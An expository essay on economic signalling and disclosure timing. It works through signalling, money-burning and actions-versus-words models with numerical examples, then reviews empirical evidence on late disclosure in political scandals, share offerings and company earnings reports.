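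An excuse for waiting is cheap talk. A firm with bad results can also say that it was waiting for an industry review, or that publication would have helped its competitors. But the buyer can check whether a review was due, and may be able to judge how much publication would have cost the firm. If the July report contains a clean test with a verifiable March date, the buyer can rely on the 0.86 and disregard the four-month delay. Suppose instead that no review was due, publishing proof would have cost little, and the report merely states that the March test was clean. Then none of these reasons explains why the firm did not publish the test in March.

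## The case that a later action restores belief

A buyer who reads in July that a March test was clean, with no proof and no good explanation for the delay, has little reason to believe it. The firm can still take an action the buyer can see, such as offering an unconditional refund. The theory of why such an action might persuade begins with Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, in which employers learn about applicants from what they have spent money or effort to do, not from what they say.

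In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Schooling does not change what anyone produces, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y and a more productive one y/2, counting effort and time as well as fees. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Workers then get either exactly y* units or none. Getting y* units raises the wage by 1, so less productive workers get none if y* is above 1, and more productive ones enrol if y*/2 is below 1. At any y* between 1 and 2, the employer is therefore right to believe that workers with y* units produce 2 and the rest produce 1.

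The general condition is that the gain from being believed must exceed the action's cost to a good sender and fall short of its cost to a bad one:

cost to a good sender < gain from being believed < cost to a bad sender

Expense alone proves nothing. If y* were 0.8, everyone would enrol, and if it were 2.5, nobody would.

Signalling can also leave good senders worse off than if nobody could signal. If y* is 1.5, a more productive worker earns 2 and pays 0.75 for schooling, which leaves 1.25. Without schooling, the employer would pay everyone 1.5, assuming the two groups are equally large.

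### From 0.4 back to 0.8

In the two-date example of release under scrutiny, the receiver's belief in a late sender was 0.4, because the late group contained 200 good senders and 300 bad ones. Suppose that 90% of those good senders and 30% of the bad ones now take some action. The group that acts contains 180 good senders and 90 bad ones, so belief in a sender who acts rises to 180/270, or 0.67. The action has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds that the sender is good from 2:3 to 2:1.

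The receiver puts the probability that a sender is good at 0.8 for an early sender who passed the test and at 0.4 for a late sender. A later action raises the late sender's figure to 0.8 if good senders are six times as likely as bad ones to take it, for instance if 90% of good senders and 15% of bad ones do. If both types are equally likely to take the action, the figure stays at 0.4.

A late sender who does not act is believed less. Of 200 good and 300 bad late senders, if 90% of the good and 30% of the bad act, 20 good and 210 bad senders do not. The belief that a sender in this group is good falls from 0.4 to 0.09.

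These rates depend on what the action costs. Suppose that one in ten late senders of each type cannot take the action, and that it costs the other good senders almost nothing. Let V be a sender's gain when belief rises from 0 to 1, with smaller rises worth proportionately less. Bad senders then imitate good ones until the gain from acting just covers their cost.

| Cost to a bad sender | Bad senders who act | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the action | Belief without it |
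|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.36V | 60% | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.58V | 30% | 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.73V | 15% | 6 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0.94V or more | none | unlimited | 1.00 | 0.06 |

A later action can bring belief back to 0.8 only if it would cost a bad sender nearly three quarters of what it could gain from being believed. A refund offer would raise belief much less if an unsafe firm expected few buyers to take it up.

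### An action that replaces the message

An action can reveal the sender's type by itself, as schooling does, making the message unnecessary. It can instead make the accompanying words more precise, or confirm an earlier message so that people believe the sender's next one.

*Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) adds a costly action to the Crawford–Sobel game described earlier, in which the sender knows a grade between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to choose a number higher than the grade by the bias b. The sender can now publicly destroy any amount of money as well as send a free message. Brand advertising is a common example, because the firm's spending on an advertisement may matter more than the advertisement's content.

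Burning money can separate the types in this game even though it costs every type the same. A sender with a high grade gains more from a high choice than a sender with a low grade does, and so will pay more for it. In the example of the safe or unsafe firm, both types gain equally from a larger order, so burning money would not show which type the firm is.

In the equilibrium that reveals everything, a sender with grade ω burns 2bω. If b is 0.12, a sender with grade 0.5 burns 0.12 and the receiver chooses 0.5. The sender would most like the receiver to choose 0.62. It could get that choice by burning another 0.029, but its payoff would improve by only 0.014 before subtracting the extra amount burned.

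At a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.134 when it pays to be fully believed, compared with 0.050 when it uses two free words and 0.098 when the receiver ignores it. Before learning its grade, this sender would therefore rather be ignored than pay to be believed. In *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning*, Karamychev and Visser (2016) prove that full revelation through burned money is never the best equilibrium for the sender in a broad class of such games, provided the receiver has a quadratic loss.

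### An action that sharpens the words

With free words alone and a bias of 0.12, "low" covers grades up to 0.26 and "high" covers the rest. Now suppose that senders with grades above 0.68 reveal them exactly by burning between 0.15 and 0.23. The others burn nothing and still have two words, which now divide at 0.10. "Low" covers a range of 0.10 instead of 0.26, and "high" covers 0.58 instead of 0.74. Both words become more precise because the senders with the highest grades no longer use them, even though those who still do burn nothing.

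The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.035 to 0.016, but the sender's average loss rises from 0.050 to 0.092.

Austen-Smith and Banks believed they had proved that burned money can always be added in this way without giving up any of the words. In *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005, published in a journal in 2007), Kartik found that their proof left out part of the effect of moving a dividing line. Their claim holds under a regularity condition, which the example above satisfies. Without that condition, Kartik shows that the highest types can still reveal themselves by burning money, but his construction uses one fewer word. Full revelation is possible with or without the condition.

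Another result in Kartik's note is more relevant to a sender whose words have lost their credibility. Except in knife-edge cases, burning money makes words informative only where they could have been informative without it. Austen-Smith and Banks had offered a counterexample, but it is not an equilibrium because some types would gain by copying others. If the bias is 0.3, for instance, a sender can prove its grade by burning money, but only the amount burned conveys information, so two different statements backed by the same sum will have the same effect.

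People rely on words more than this theory suggests. In *Money talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) ran the game with 220 participants in Amsterdam. Senders saw a number from 0 to 10, then chose a free message and an amount to burn. The bias was 1, 2 or 4, equivalent to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 on the scale used here.

With the smallest bias, senders mostly talked and burned little money. As the bias grew, those with high numbers burned more, though far less than full revelation requires. Over the last 20 rounds, the correlation between messages and receivers' choices was 0.94, 0.82 and 0.45, from the smallest bias to the largest. In equilibrium, the correlation at the largest bias would be zero, because costless messages can carry no information there.

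Receivers discounted a message less when the sender had burned money, and those messages were in fact less exaggerated. The difference in exaggeration may be partly because nobody could claim more than 10 and the senders who burned money mostly had high numbers, which left them little room to exaggerate. Burning money raised the sender's payoff only when the number was high.

### An action that confirms an old message

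Suppose the July report promises repairs and the firm carries them out in October. The buyer now knows that the firm kept its promise, which may make its next promise more credible. But the repairs improve the buyer's opinion of the firm only if an unsafe firm would have been less likely to make them.

Spence treats a reputation for accurate reporting as an alternative to costly signals. A sender who expects to return to the market can build that reputation so as to be believed later, while a job applicant who appears only once or twice has little reason to do so and must signal through schooling instead.

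*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* models a public record of this kind. Members of two groups meet in turn, and one of them can pay to send a reassuring message before both decide whether to fight. Occasionally the message and what followed it become public. In one equilibrium, after the first time a reassuring message followed by peace becomes public, everyone keeps the peace. In another, after a reassuring message followed by conflict becomes public, later receivers disregard all such messages. Both equilibria exist under the same conditions, so the effect of confirming a message depends partly on how later receivers expect one another to treat the record.

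### Whether the delay itself can be the payment

Spence counts time among the costs of signalling, so a sender might argue that its delay was a costly signal. Suppose that being believed is worth 12 to both safe and unsafe firms, and that each month of waiting costs a safe firm 2 and an unsafe firm 4. A safe firm would then wait up to six months to be believed and an unsafe firm only three, so any wait between three and six months distinguishes the two.

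A wait that costs safe and unsafe firms the same does not reliably separate them. When both gain equally from being believed, delay can serve as burned money only if it costs the unsafe firm more. If it costs the safe firm more, a wait long enough to deter unsafe firms will already have deterred safe ones. When their gains differ, each firm's cost has to be compared with its own gain.

Bargaining can meet this condition. Suppose a machine is worth 100 to an eager buyer and 70 to a reluctant one. Both would like to claim that they cannot pay more than 50, but that claim is cheap talk. The seller asks 60 today but will accept 50 from a buyer who waits, and waiting reduces the buyer's gain from the deal by 30%.

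| Buyer | Gain from the lower price | Cost of waiting | Buys today | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 10 | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Reluctant | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

The last two columns give the buyer's payoff. Only the reluctant buyer waits, so waiting proves the buyer's reluctance, which words alone could not do. Admati and Perry, in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, find equilibria in which bargainers delay to show their strength, and the delay persists even when they could make offers in quick succession. Cramton (1992), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, extends the idea to a buyer and a seller who both have private information. The one who expects to gain more from the trade is more impatient and concedes earlier.

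Whether its product is safe or not, a firm that is already selling it loses no sales by publishing the safety report in July instead of May if buyers order anyway. A firm that holds back the product until the report is ready does give up sales, but this is evidence of safety only if an unsafe firm would have found the same wait less worthwhile.

### How small the cost can be

In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, the reassuring message conveys no information when it is free, so the paper attaches a small cost to sending it. The cost is lowest for normal senders with a reassuring memory of the other group, higher for normal senders with an alarming memory, and at least as high for bad senders, who always fight. In the proposed equilibrium, only normal senders with a reassuring memory send the message, and the receiver sometimes cooperates after receiving it.

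According to the paper, these costs can be arbitrarily small, but that conflicts with its own account of when the receiver should cooperate. Suppose each side gets 1 from peace and 0 from mutual conflict, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. A normal player should then keep the peace only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Suppose an alarmed sender thinks there is a 40% chance that the other group is bad. If this sender sends the message and then attacks, it expects to gain 0.3 times the probability that a normal receiver cooperates. If the message costs 0.01, the sender will refrain from sending it only if that probability is at most one in thirty. But when cooperation is that unlikely, even a reassured sender would attack, so the receiver has no reason to cooperate.

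With these payoffs, sending the message must lower an alarmed sender's payoff by at least 0.15 for it to work. As the paper argues, some information can be restored if some types of sender lose more than others, but the loss to the types that must be kept from imitating has to be substantial compared with what they would gain.

### When doing nothing is the good sign

Skipping a costly action usually lowers belief, as in the earlier table, but not always. Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, study a labour market in which some firms have better information about workers than others. Some able workers skip the costly signal because the better-informed firms hire them without it.

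Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, go further and describe a case in which inaction proves strength. A state holds a prize that a rival may try to seize. A strong state would fight for it, while a weak one would give it up. In one of their numerical examples, the prize is worth 0.8 to a weak state. The rival always attacks a state it knows to be weak but holds back 40% of the time from one it knows to be strong, so passing as strong is worth 0.32 to a weak state. Being recognised as strong is worth 1.08 to a strong state, because it may avoid a war.

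If the state already knows its type, it can prove its strength only by burning at least 0.32, for example on military exercises. It can burn less if it adopts a binding rule before it knows its type and the rival sees that rule. The rule, such as a law or an automated system, fixes how much the state will burn if it turns out strong and how much if it turns out weak. A weak state can then no longer imitate a strong one, so the rival only has to be able to tell the two actions apart. One type can do nothing and the other can burn the smallest sum available, say 0.1.

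The expected cost is lowest when the less likely type burns money. If the state has a 70% chance of being strong, the best rule is for a weak state to burn 0.1 and a strong one to burn nothing. The expected cost is then 0.03, compared with 0.22 without the rule, and a rival who sees no money burned concludes that the state is strong.

A firm could do something similar before testing its product, by signing a public contract to pay a fixed sum on a set date if the results are bad. If the date passed without a payment, buyers could infer that the results were good. The contract would have to be enforceable, because an unsafe firm would rather keep the money and pass for a safe one. The firm would also have to sign it before getting the results. A firm that has had its results since March cannot make the same commitment in July, because it already knows whether it would have to pay.

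## The case against relying on observed actions

In the signalling examples so far, the sender gives something up to be believed. But an action can also affect the receiver directly, and a sender who knows the receiver is watching may choose an action that is worse for her than the one it would have chosen unobserved. Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff (2014), in *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?*, ask when a receiver does better by committing in advance to ignore the action and rely on the message alone.

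In their example, the Carbon Party is in power and the Green Party will replace it. Each party sets the level of carbon emissions while in office, and the right level, θ, depends on climate science that only the Carbon Party knows. The Carbon Party sets emissions at a₁ and makes a statement about θ that is pure cheap talk. The Green Party then sets emissions at a₂. It can see a₁ only if it investigates, and it can promise beforehand not to investigate.

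The Green Party wants both levels to equal θ, and the Carbon Party wants both to be higher by b:

Green Party's loss = (a₁ − θ)² + (a₂ − θ)²

Carbon Party's loss = (a₁ − θ − b)² + (a₂ − θ − b)²

Anderlini and colleagues call this an ideological bias, because the parties disagree in the same way about every decision, whoever makes it.

### What being watched does to the action

Suppose the Green Party has promised not to look at the Carbon Party's emissions. Those emissions then can't influence the Green Party's later choice, so the Carbon Party chooses its own favourite level, θ + b, and the Green Party loses b². In its own term, the Green Party has only the statement to go on. If it ignored the statement and chose the average value of θ, its expected loss would be the variance, Var(θ). Its total expected loss from relying on words is therefore at most b² + Var(θ).

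Now suppose the Green Party will look, and expects emissions to be θ + k for some constant k. It will subtract k from what it sees and set a₂ = a₁ − k. If x is the amount by which the Carbon Party exceeds θ, the Carbon Party chooses x to minimise

(x − b)² + (x − k − b)²

The best choice is x = b + k/2. In equilibrium the Green Party's expectation is correct, so x = k, which gives k = 2b. The Carbon Party sets emissions at θ + 2b, above its preferred level, because each extra unit would raise the Green Party's estimate of θ. The Green Party allows for this and works out θ exactly, so it loses nothing in its own term. But emissions in the previous term were 2b too high for the Green Party, a loss of 4b².

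This matches Proposition 2 of Anderlini and colleagues. They find infinitely many other equilibria in which the observed action reveals θ, but the Carbon Party overshoots at least as far in all of them as in this equilibrium, which both parties prefer.

Words are certainly better for the Green Party when 4b² is greater than b² + Var(θ), which is the same as b being greater than √(Var(θ)/3). With a variance of 1, this threshold is about 0.58.

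| Bias b | Green Party's loss if it looks | Carbon Party's loss if watched | Most either party can lose if the Green Party relies on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.58 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |

Above a bias of 1, the Carbon Party also prefers not to be watched, so both would agree to the promise.

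The last column assumes that the message conveys nothing. If it conveys something, relying on it becomes better than watching actions at a smaller bias. In the Crawford–Sobel example described earlier, where θ is a grade between 0 and 1, a bias of 0.12 allows two credible messages, which leave an average squared error of 0.035. Watching would remove that error but add about 0.040 to the loss from the first action, so relying on the message is slightly better. At a bias of 0.08, three credible messages leave an error of 0.026 and watching adds only 0.018, so watching is better. The switch comes at a bias of about 0.11, compared with 0.17 under the formula that ignores the message.

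The overshoot is a little smaller in that example because the grade has a lowest possible value. A sender with a grade of zero cannot be mistaken for anything worse, so it takes its favourite action, b. The excess rises towards 2b as the grade increases. Anderlini and colleagues assume that θ has no lowest value.

### Why the promise has to come first

Once the Carbon Party has set its emissions, the Green Party can only gain by looking, because the action reveals θ and the overshoot has already happened. The Carbon Party knows this, so it overshoots unless something holds the Green Party to a promise not to look. A party that wins power can usually undo such a promise by changing the law. *Auditing, disclosure, and verification in decentralized decision problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016), the published version of the paper, suggests that this is partly why people see political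 investigations as partisan witch hunts. It mentions national security as an exception, since parties sometimes agree to forgo public audits in that area.

The Green Party could check the science itself, but in the model the receiver never does, even when checking costs almost nothing. If the Carbon Party expected a check, it would have no reason to overshoot and would choose θ + b. But that action would reveal θ, so the Green Party would skip the check and infer θ from the action. The Carbon Party would foresee this and overshoot after all.

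The problem would be solved if the Green Party could bind itself to check the facts regardless of the action it observed. It would then lose only b² plus the cost of checking. That is less than it loses by observing the action and, if the cost is low, less than it loses by relying on what the sender says. The model doesn't allow such a promise, but the promise corresponds to a rule that requires hard evidence from the sender.

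### When looking is better

The result changes if each party is biased only about its own decision. Anderlini and colleagues call this an agency bias and think it is more typical of companies. Suppose θ is the right amount to spend on executive perks such as private jets. A manager in office wants to spend b more than θ. After retiring with shares in the company, the manager wants the successor to spend exactly θ. The successor also wants to spend more than θ while in office, but would have liked the predecessor to spend only θ.

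An unwatched manager spends θ + b. If the successor will look and expects spending of θ + k, the successor infers θ and then spends b more than that, or a₁ − k + b. With x again for the excess over θ, the manager now minimises

(x − b)² + (x − k + b)²

The best choice is x = k/2, which equals k only if both are zero. The manager therefore spends exactly θ. Higher spending would make the successor think more perks were justified, and the retired manager's shares would lose value. This concern exactly offsets the manager's own taste for perks.

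A successor who observes the manager's action gets the ideal outcome in both periods, a loss of zero. Relying on the message instead would mean a loss of b² plus any loss from the uncertainty it leaves. Observing the action is therefore better for the successor at every value of b (Proposition 4 of the 2014 paper). But the manager loses 2b² and would prefer not to be observed if b² is greater than the variance of θ.

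The excess cancels exactly only if the manager cares equally about both periods. If the later period counts for a fraction δ as much, the same algebra gives watched spending of θ + (1 − δ)b, so at δ = 0.8 a fifth of the excess remains. In the ideological case, discounting reduces the watched action from θ + 2b to θ + (1 + δ)b.

Both cases follow from one formula. Let b be how far the sender wants its own action to exceed the receiver's ideal, and let c be how far it wants her later decision to exceed the one she would make if she knew θ. Without discounting, the watched action is

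θ + b + c

The action reveals θ in both the ideological case, where c = b, and the agency case, where c = −b. Looking at the action changes the receiver's loss on the first action from b² to (b + c)², but removes the uncertainty that words would have left. She should look if removing that uncertainty is worth more than the extra distortion. If c is between −2b and 0, looking reduces both the distortion and the uncertainty.

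A firm selling a machine with some unknown danger could easily be in the ideological case. It wants to fit fewer guards than buyers would like, and it wants buyers to think the danger is small. If buyers assume that a heavily guarded machine is dangerous, the firm will fit even fewer guards. Buyers who understand this can work out how dangerous the machine is, but they still have to use a machine with fewer guards than they want.

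### How the power to act can weaken words

In the example of the two parties, the sender acts before the receiver decides, but a sender who can act afterwards may also be harder to believe. Levit (2017), in *When Words Speak Louder Without Actions*, studies a boss (the sender) who knows the right size for a project, θ, and advises a subordinate who would like the project to be larger by b. The advice is cheap talk. The subordinate chooses a size, and the boss can then cut it. A cut lowers the boss's payoff by δ times its square and the subordinate's by τ times its square.

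If both care about the squared distance from their ideal size, the boss removes a share 1/(1 + δ) of any excess over θ. Suppose δ is 1 and τ is zero. The boss then removes half the excess, so a subordinate who wants to end up b above θ aims for 2b above it. This gives the boss a stronger reason to understate θ, which in turn gives the subordinate a stronger reason to discount the advice. In general, the subordinate behaves as if the bias were

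b(1 + δ) / (δ + τ/δ)

This is larger than b whenever δ is larger than τ, that is, whenever cuts cost the boss more than they cost the subordinate.

Let θ be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let b be 0.13. Without the power to cut, the boss has two credible words. With it, at δ = 1 and τ = 0, the effective bias is 0.26, which is too large for any word to be credible. Levit's formulas then give these average losses for the boss, including the cost of cuts:

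| | Boss cannot cut the project | Boss can cut the project |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss gives no advice** | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| **Boss gives advice** | 0.055 | 0.075 |

The power to cut helps a boss who can't communicate but leaves one who can worse off. Making cuts easier for the boss may make matters worse. At δ = 0.5, with τ still zero, the subordinate aims for 3b above θ. The published version, *Words Speak Louder without Actions* (Levit, 2020), concludes that the harm is most likely when intervention is easy or the conflict of interest is severe.

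The subordinate has a second reason to disregard advice. Suppose there are only two possible projects, and the boss recommends the small one. The subordinate can pick the large one anyway, knowing that the boss will step in if it is very bad. If the boss lets it stand, the subordinate learns that it isn't. Disobedience is therefore safer than it would be under a boss who couldn't intervene.

This reasoning assumes that being overruled does the subordinate little harm. If each cut harmed the subordinate three times as much as it harmed the boss, with δ = 1 and τ = 3, the effective bias would fall from 0.13 to 0.065, and the boss could send three credible messages instead of two. A boss who could commit to cutting every project back to exactly θ would be fully believed, because the subordinate would gain nothing by overshooting.

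*Governing Through Communication and Intervention* (Levit 2014), an earlier version of the model, includes interventions that always fail, so the boss's effort is only burned money. The subordinate can change course after seeing that effort. The possibility of intervening still makes the boss's original advice less effective, because the subordinate can wait to see whether the boss cares enough to pay. In Austen-Smith and Banks's model, burned money can make messages more precise, but there the sender burns it before the receiver decides.

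### When the sender wants to watch the receivers

Observable actions can weaken cheap talk even when they are not the sender's own. *Informational Cascades Elicit Private Information* (Gossner and Melissas, 2003) models at least five investors considering the same project, which is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success pays 1 and failure pays nothing. Each investor has a private hint, good or bad, and one of them tells the others which kind she has. Everyone can then invest immediately or wait to see who invests before deciding.

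Suppose that each hint is right 70% of the time and investing costs 0.6. An investor with a bad hint puts the chance of success at 0.3. A believable report of a good hint would raise this only to 0.5, so this investor would still not invest at once. The same report would raise the estimate of an investor with a good hint from 0.7 to 0.84, and more of these investors would invest immediately.

A sender with a bad hint would like people with good hints to invest early, because she could then learn more about how many there are by counting the early investors. She would therefore report a good hint whether or not she had one, so the others ignore her report. If nobody could observe early investments, she would have no reason to lie, and even the slightest risk to her reputation would keep her honest.

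At a cost of 0.45, investors can believe the sender. A good report raises even a pessimistic investor's estimate to 0.5, which is above the cost, so everyone may invest at once regardless of their own hints, which economists call an informational cascade. A sender who lied to start a cascade would learn nothing from it, because everyone does the same thing. If she admits to a bad hint instead, some investors with good hints still invest early, and she can learn from them. A babbling equilibrium also exists at this cost.

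A better-informed sender is easier to believe. If her hint were right 80% of the time, a good report would raise a pessimist's estimate to 0.63. She could then start a cascade even at a cost of 0.6, so honesty would be possible there too.

### The reply from the signalling view

None of these models shows that actions are uninformative. The Green Party learns θ exactly by observing the action, but it dislikes the extra pollution. An unconditional refund doesn't have this drawback, because it benefits the buyer. If safe firms offer refunds more often than unsafe ones, a buyer has no reason to promise to ignore refunds.

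The results also depend on the kind of bias, as the agency case shows. Anderlini and colleagues accept that their overall results would change if preferences were different enough. Levit's result reverses when being overruled hurts the subordinate more than it hurts the boss. The sender in Gossner and Melissas's model lies to learn from other people's choices, and a firm that already had conclusive test results would not have that reason to lie.

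The sender also distorts its action only if it expects to be observed. Suppose the Carbon Party thought that nobody would look, chose θ + b, and then had its records leaked. The Green Party could subtract b and learn θ at a total loss of b², less than under either policy it could have announced. But it would need to know whether the Carbon Party had expected to be observed. If it wrongly assumed that the Carbon Party had overshot to θ + 2b, it would underestimate θ by b. The Green Party also couldn't do this again, because later governments would expect leaks.

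Spot checks are a more durable compromise. With a variance of 1 and a bias of 0.58, a Green Party that learns nothing from the statement loses 1.33 whether it always looks or never does. If it could commit to looking half the time, the Carbon Party would set emissions at θ + 1.5b, and by the same algebra the Green Party's expected loss would be 1.25.

The argument for ignoring a firm's actions doesn't apply to a buyer who reads a report in July about a product the firm shipped in May, because ignoring those actions can't improve them. She should use any she can observe, allowing for what the firm expected her to see. But she can still decide how to judge the firm's next product, and if she announces that she will judge it by its guards, the firm may fit fewer of them.

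## Whether late disclosure goes with bad news in practice

Researchers have studied late disclosure in political scandals, share offerings and company accounts. In most of their data, late messages contain worse news on average. This doesn't prove that anyone held the news back, or show whether audiences react to the delay itself or only to the content.

### Scandals before an election

Gratton and colleagues tested their model's prediction that false allegations come out closer to an election than true ones. Such allegations fall between cheap talk and hard evidence. The researchers started from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan's record of when the Washington Post first mentioned each new scandal about a US president between 1977 and 2008. They kept the 15 scandals from the first terms of five presidents who ran for re-election, from Jimmy Carter to George W. Bush.

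They then searched later news coverage, court decisions and books, and coded a scandal as real if they found evidence of damaging conduct by the president, close family or appointees. They coded it as fake if a libel case succeeded or everyone involved was cleared of wrongdoing. Most of the fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term. Holden's article for UNSW gives two examples of late fakes: a claim in October 1980 that Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence, and a claim in 1996 that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents.

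With so few cases, the difference over the whole term could be due to chance (p = 0.114). It is much clearer (p = 0.003) in the last 60 weeks, which Gratton and colleagues treat as the campaign, but that result is based on ten scandals.

Real scandals don't bunch up before the election as the false ones do, so senders' wish to speak when voters are paying attention can't alone explain the timing. But the data can't show whether the people behind the false stories held them back or got them late. The coding may also favour the theory, because a scandal that breaks just before a president loses office may be investigated less afterwards, which would leave fewer late scandals confirmed. The data also don't include voters' reactions, so they can't show whether anyone discounted the late stories.

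### Share offerings

After a company announces that it will sell shares to the public, investors can study its prospectus until the first day of trading. The company has considerable control over the length of this gap, and a short gap corresponds to a late release in the model. Gratton and colleagues compared the gaps for US offerings from 1983 to 2016 and counted a company as good if its shares beat the market after the first day of trading. They had three years of returns for 529 companies and five years for 403.

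Good companies tended to leave longer gaps, and the difference is statistically significant at both horizons (p = 0.001 at three years and p < 0.001 at five). The model also makes a stronger prediction, that the ratio of bad to good companies rises steadily as the gap gets shorter. The five-year data are consistent with this (p = 0.361), but the three-year data are not (p < 0.001). Gratton and colleagues consider the clearer pattern at five years consistent with private information reaching the market slowly. Their tests compare which group tends to have longer gaps but don't estimate the difference in days.

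The pattern doesn't imply that investors overpaid for companies with short gaps. Suppose a share turns out to be worth 1 if the company is good and 0 if it is bad. If 40% of companies with short gaps are good, a fair opening price is 0.40. At that price, 40% of the shares gain 150% and the rest lose everything, so the average return is zero. If 80% of companies with long gaps are good, a fair price is 0.80, and the average return is also zero. The test assumes that the opening price reflects the gap in this way, so it isn't evidence that investors noticed the gap.

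Gratton and colleagues also accept that a weak company may leave a short gap because it needs the money sooner, not because it fears scrutiny.

### Accounts that miss an expected date

Company accounts provide much larger samples, and the share price shows how investors react when a report fails to appear and when it arrives. Auditors check the annual accounts, so the figures are close to hard evidence, but they remain open to dispute because managers have some discretion over them.

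Chambers and Penman (1984), in *Timeliness of Reporting and the Stock-Price Reaction to Earnings Announcements*, studied 100 New York Stock Exchange companies from 1970 to 1976. According to Cheung and Yau (1995), in *Price Effects of Relative Reporting Delay of Same-Day Earnings and Dividend Announcements*, the study found that late companies' shares lost value relative to the market around the date when investors expected the report, and lost more when it arrived. Investors therefore treated the missed date as bad news but underestimated how bad. If they had judged the delay correctly, the report would have brought no further surprise on average.

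Researchers at that time had to estimate a company's expected reporting date from its past habits. From 1995, thousands of companies told a data service when they planned to report. Bagnoli, Kross and Watts (2002), in *The Information in Management's Expected Earnings Report Date*, used these dates, which were far more accurate than the old estimates. When companies missed their own date, the earnings they later reported fell short of analysts' forecasts by about one cent per share for each day of delay. Their share prices fell on the missed date and kept falling as the delay grew.

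Kim, Pierce and Yeung (2019) note in *Eleventh-Hour Earnings Management and Financial Reporting Timeliness* that analysts left their published forecasts unchanged after 91% of the missed dates in Bagnoli and colleagues' data. The shortfall of a cent a day is therefore measured mostly against forecasts made before the missed date.

Kim and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Cohen and others in which about 80% of early reports beat expectations, while more than 70% of late ones fell short. The odds of good news were therefore about 4 to 1 for early reports and at best 3 to 7 for late ones, at least a ninefold difference. But nearly three in ten late reports contained good news, so a reader who assumed every late report was bad news would often be wrong.

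A company can also schedule its earnings report later than usual instead of missing a date. *Time Will Tell* (2018) found that companies that did so went on to report worse news than those that chose an earlier date. The dates were public weeks ahead, but share prices didn't reflect their implications until the earnings came out. According to Kim and colleagues, companies that chose a later date did 1.3% worse than the market in the following month, and those that chose an earlier one did 1.3% better.

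Livnat and Zhang found something similar for 2006 to 2013. According to Swedroe's summary in *More On The Bad News Delay*, companies that postponed a date they had already given lost 1.77% from two days after the change until the day after the report.

In these two studies, investors responded mainly to the content of the disclosure, although the postponed date was already a warning. In Bagnoli and colleagues' study, investors responded to the delay itself. A missed date may be easier to notice than a rescheduled one.

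### When the date has nothing to do with the news

People can react to the date of a message without inferring anything about its sender. In *Calendar rotations*, Noh, So and Verdi (2021) separated the two by studying date shifts unrelated to what a company has to report. For example, a company that always reports on the fourth Tuesday of the month reports on the 22nd if the month begins on a Tuesday, but on the 28th if it begins on a Wednesday. Reports that the calendar moved earlier received more attention from investors and the media, and the shares earned higher returns. Some of the penalty for lateness may therefore come from reporting when people are less interested.

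Companies might also time their announcements for an hour when few people are watching. Cheung and Yau looked at 894 cases from 1979 to 1986 in which a company announced both earnings and a dividend on a Friday. In 11 cases, the company announced the dividend before the market closed and the earnings after. Those companies' shares fell by about 1.1% relative to the market on the following Monday. Eleven cases is a very small sample. Investors had also read the earnings by Monday, so the fall may have been a response to the figures rather than their timing.

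### Reports that miss a legal deadline

US law sets deadlines for companies to file quarterly and annual accounts. A company that can't meet a deadline must file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator, giving a reason and stating whether it expects to file within a grace period of five days for quarterly accounts or 15 for annual ones. A company that files within the grace period avoids the regulator's penalties. Bartov and Konchitchki (2017), in *SEC Filings, Regulatory Deadlines, and Capital Market Consequences*, studied 2,115 companies that filed this notice for the first time, for accounting periods ending between 2000 and 2008.

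In the five days around the notice, the shares fell by 2.93% relative to expected returns if the quarterly report was late and by 1.96% if the annual report was. Bartov and Konchitchki suggest that investors see a late quarterly report as a sign of deeper trouble because it takes less work to prepare than an annual one. The shares also fell when the company said it would file within the grace period, so fear of penalties can't easily explain the whole reaction.

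The statement about the grace period is close to cheap talk when the company makes it, but within days everyone learns whether it was true.

| Accounts | Late companies | Said they would meet the grace period | Said so and met it | Said so and missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1,048 | 900 | 454 | 446 |
| Annual | 1,067 | 933 | 715 | 218 |

Among companies that did not say they would file within the grace period, 60 of the 148 with late quarterly accounts and 83 of the 134 with late annual accounts still did. Companies that filed in time were therefore only about 1.06 times as likely to have said they would as companies that missed the deadline for quarterly accounts, and about 1.11 times as likely for annual ones. The statement should have raised a reader's estimate of the chance that a company would file in time from 49% to 50% for quarterly accounts, and from 75% to 77% for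 annual ones.

Investors didn't take these statements at face value. Among companies that said they would meet the grace period, those that later missed it had seen their shares fall further when the notice came out. Investors must have been using other information, possibly including the reason for the delay. Among late quarterly filers, 59% of those that blamed accounting problems missed the grace period, compared with 51% overall.

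The reasons companies gave for their delays also support the innocent explanation that bad news takes longer to prepare. Delays attributed to accounting problems averaged 41 days, compared with 13 for those attributed to corporate events such as staff turnover. A company with accounting problems may be working as fast as it can. The delay is still a bad sign for investors, because late companies were in worse condition whatever their motives. Their return on assets was negative in the period of the notice and in the next two quarters, and 16.2% of them stopped trading on their exchange within two years for reasons other than a merger, compared with 6.9% of companies in general.

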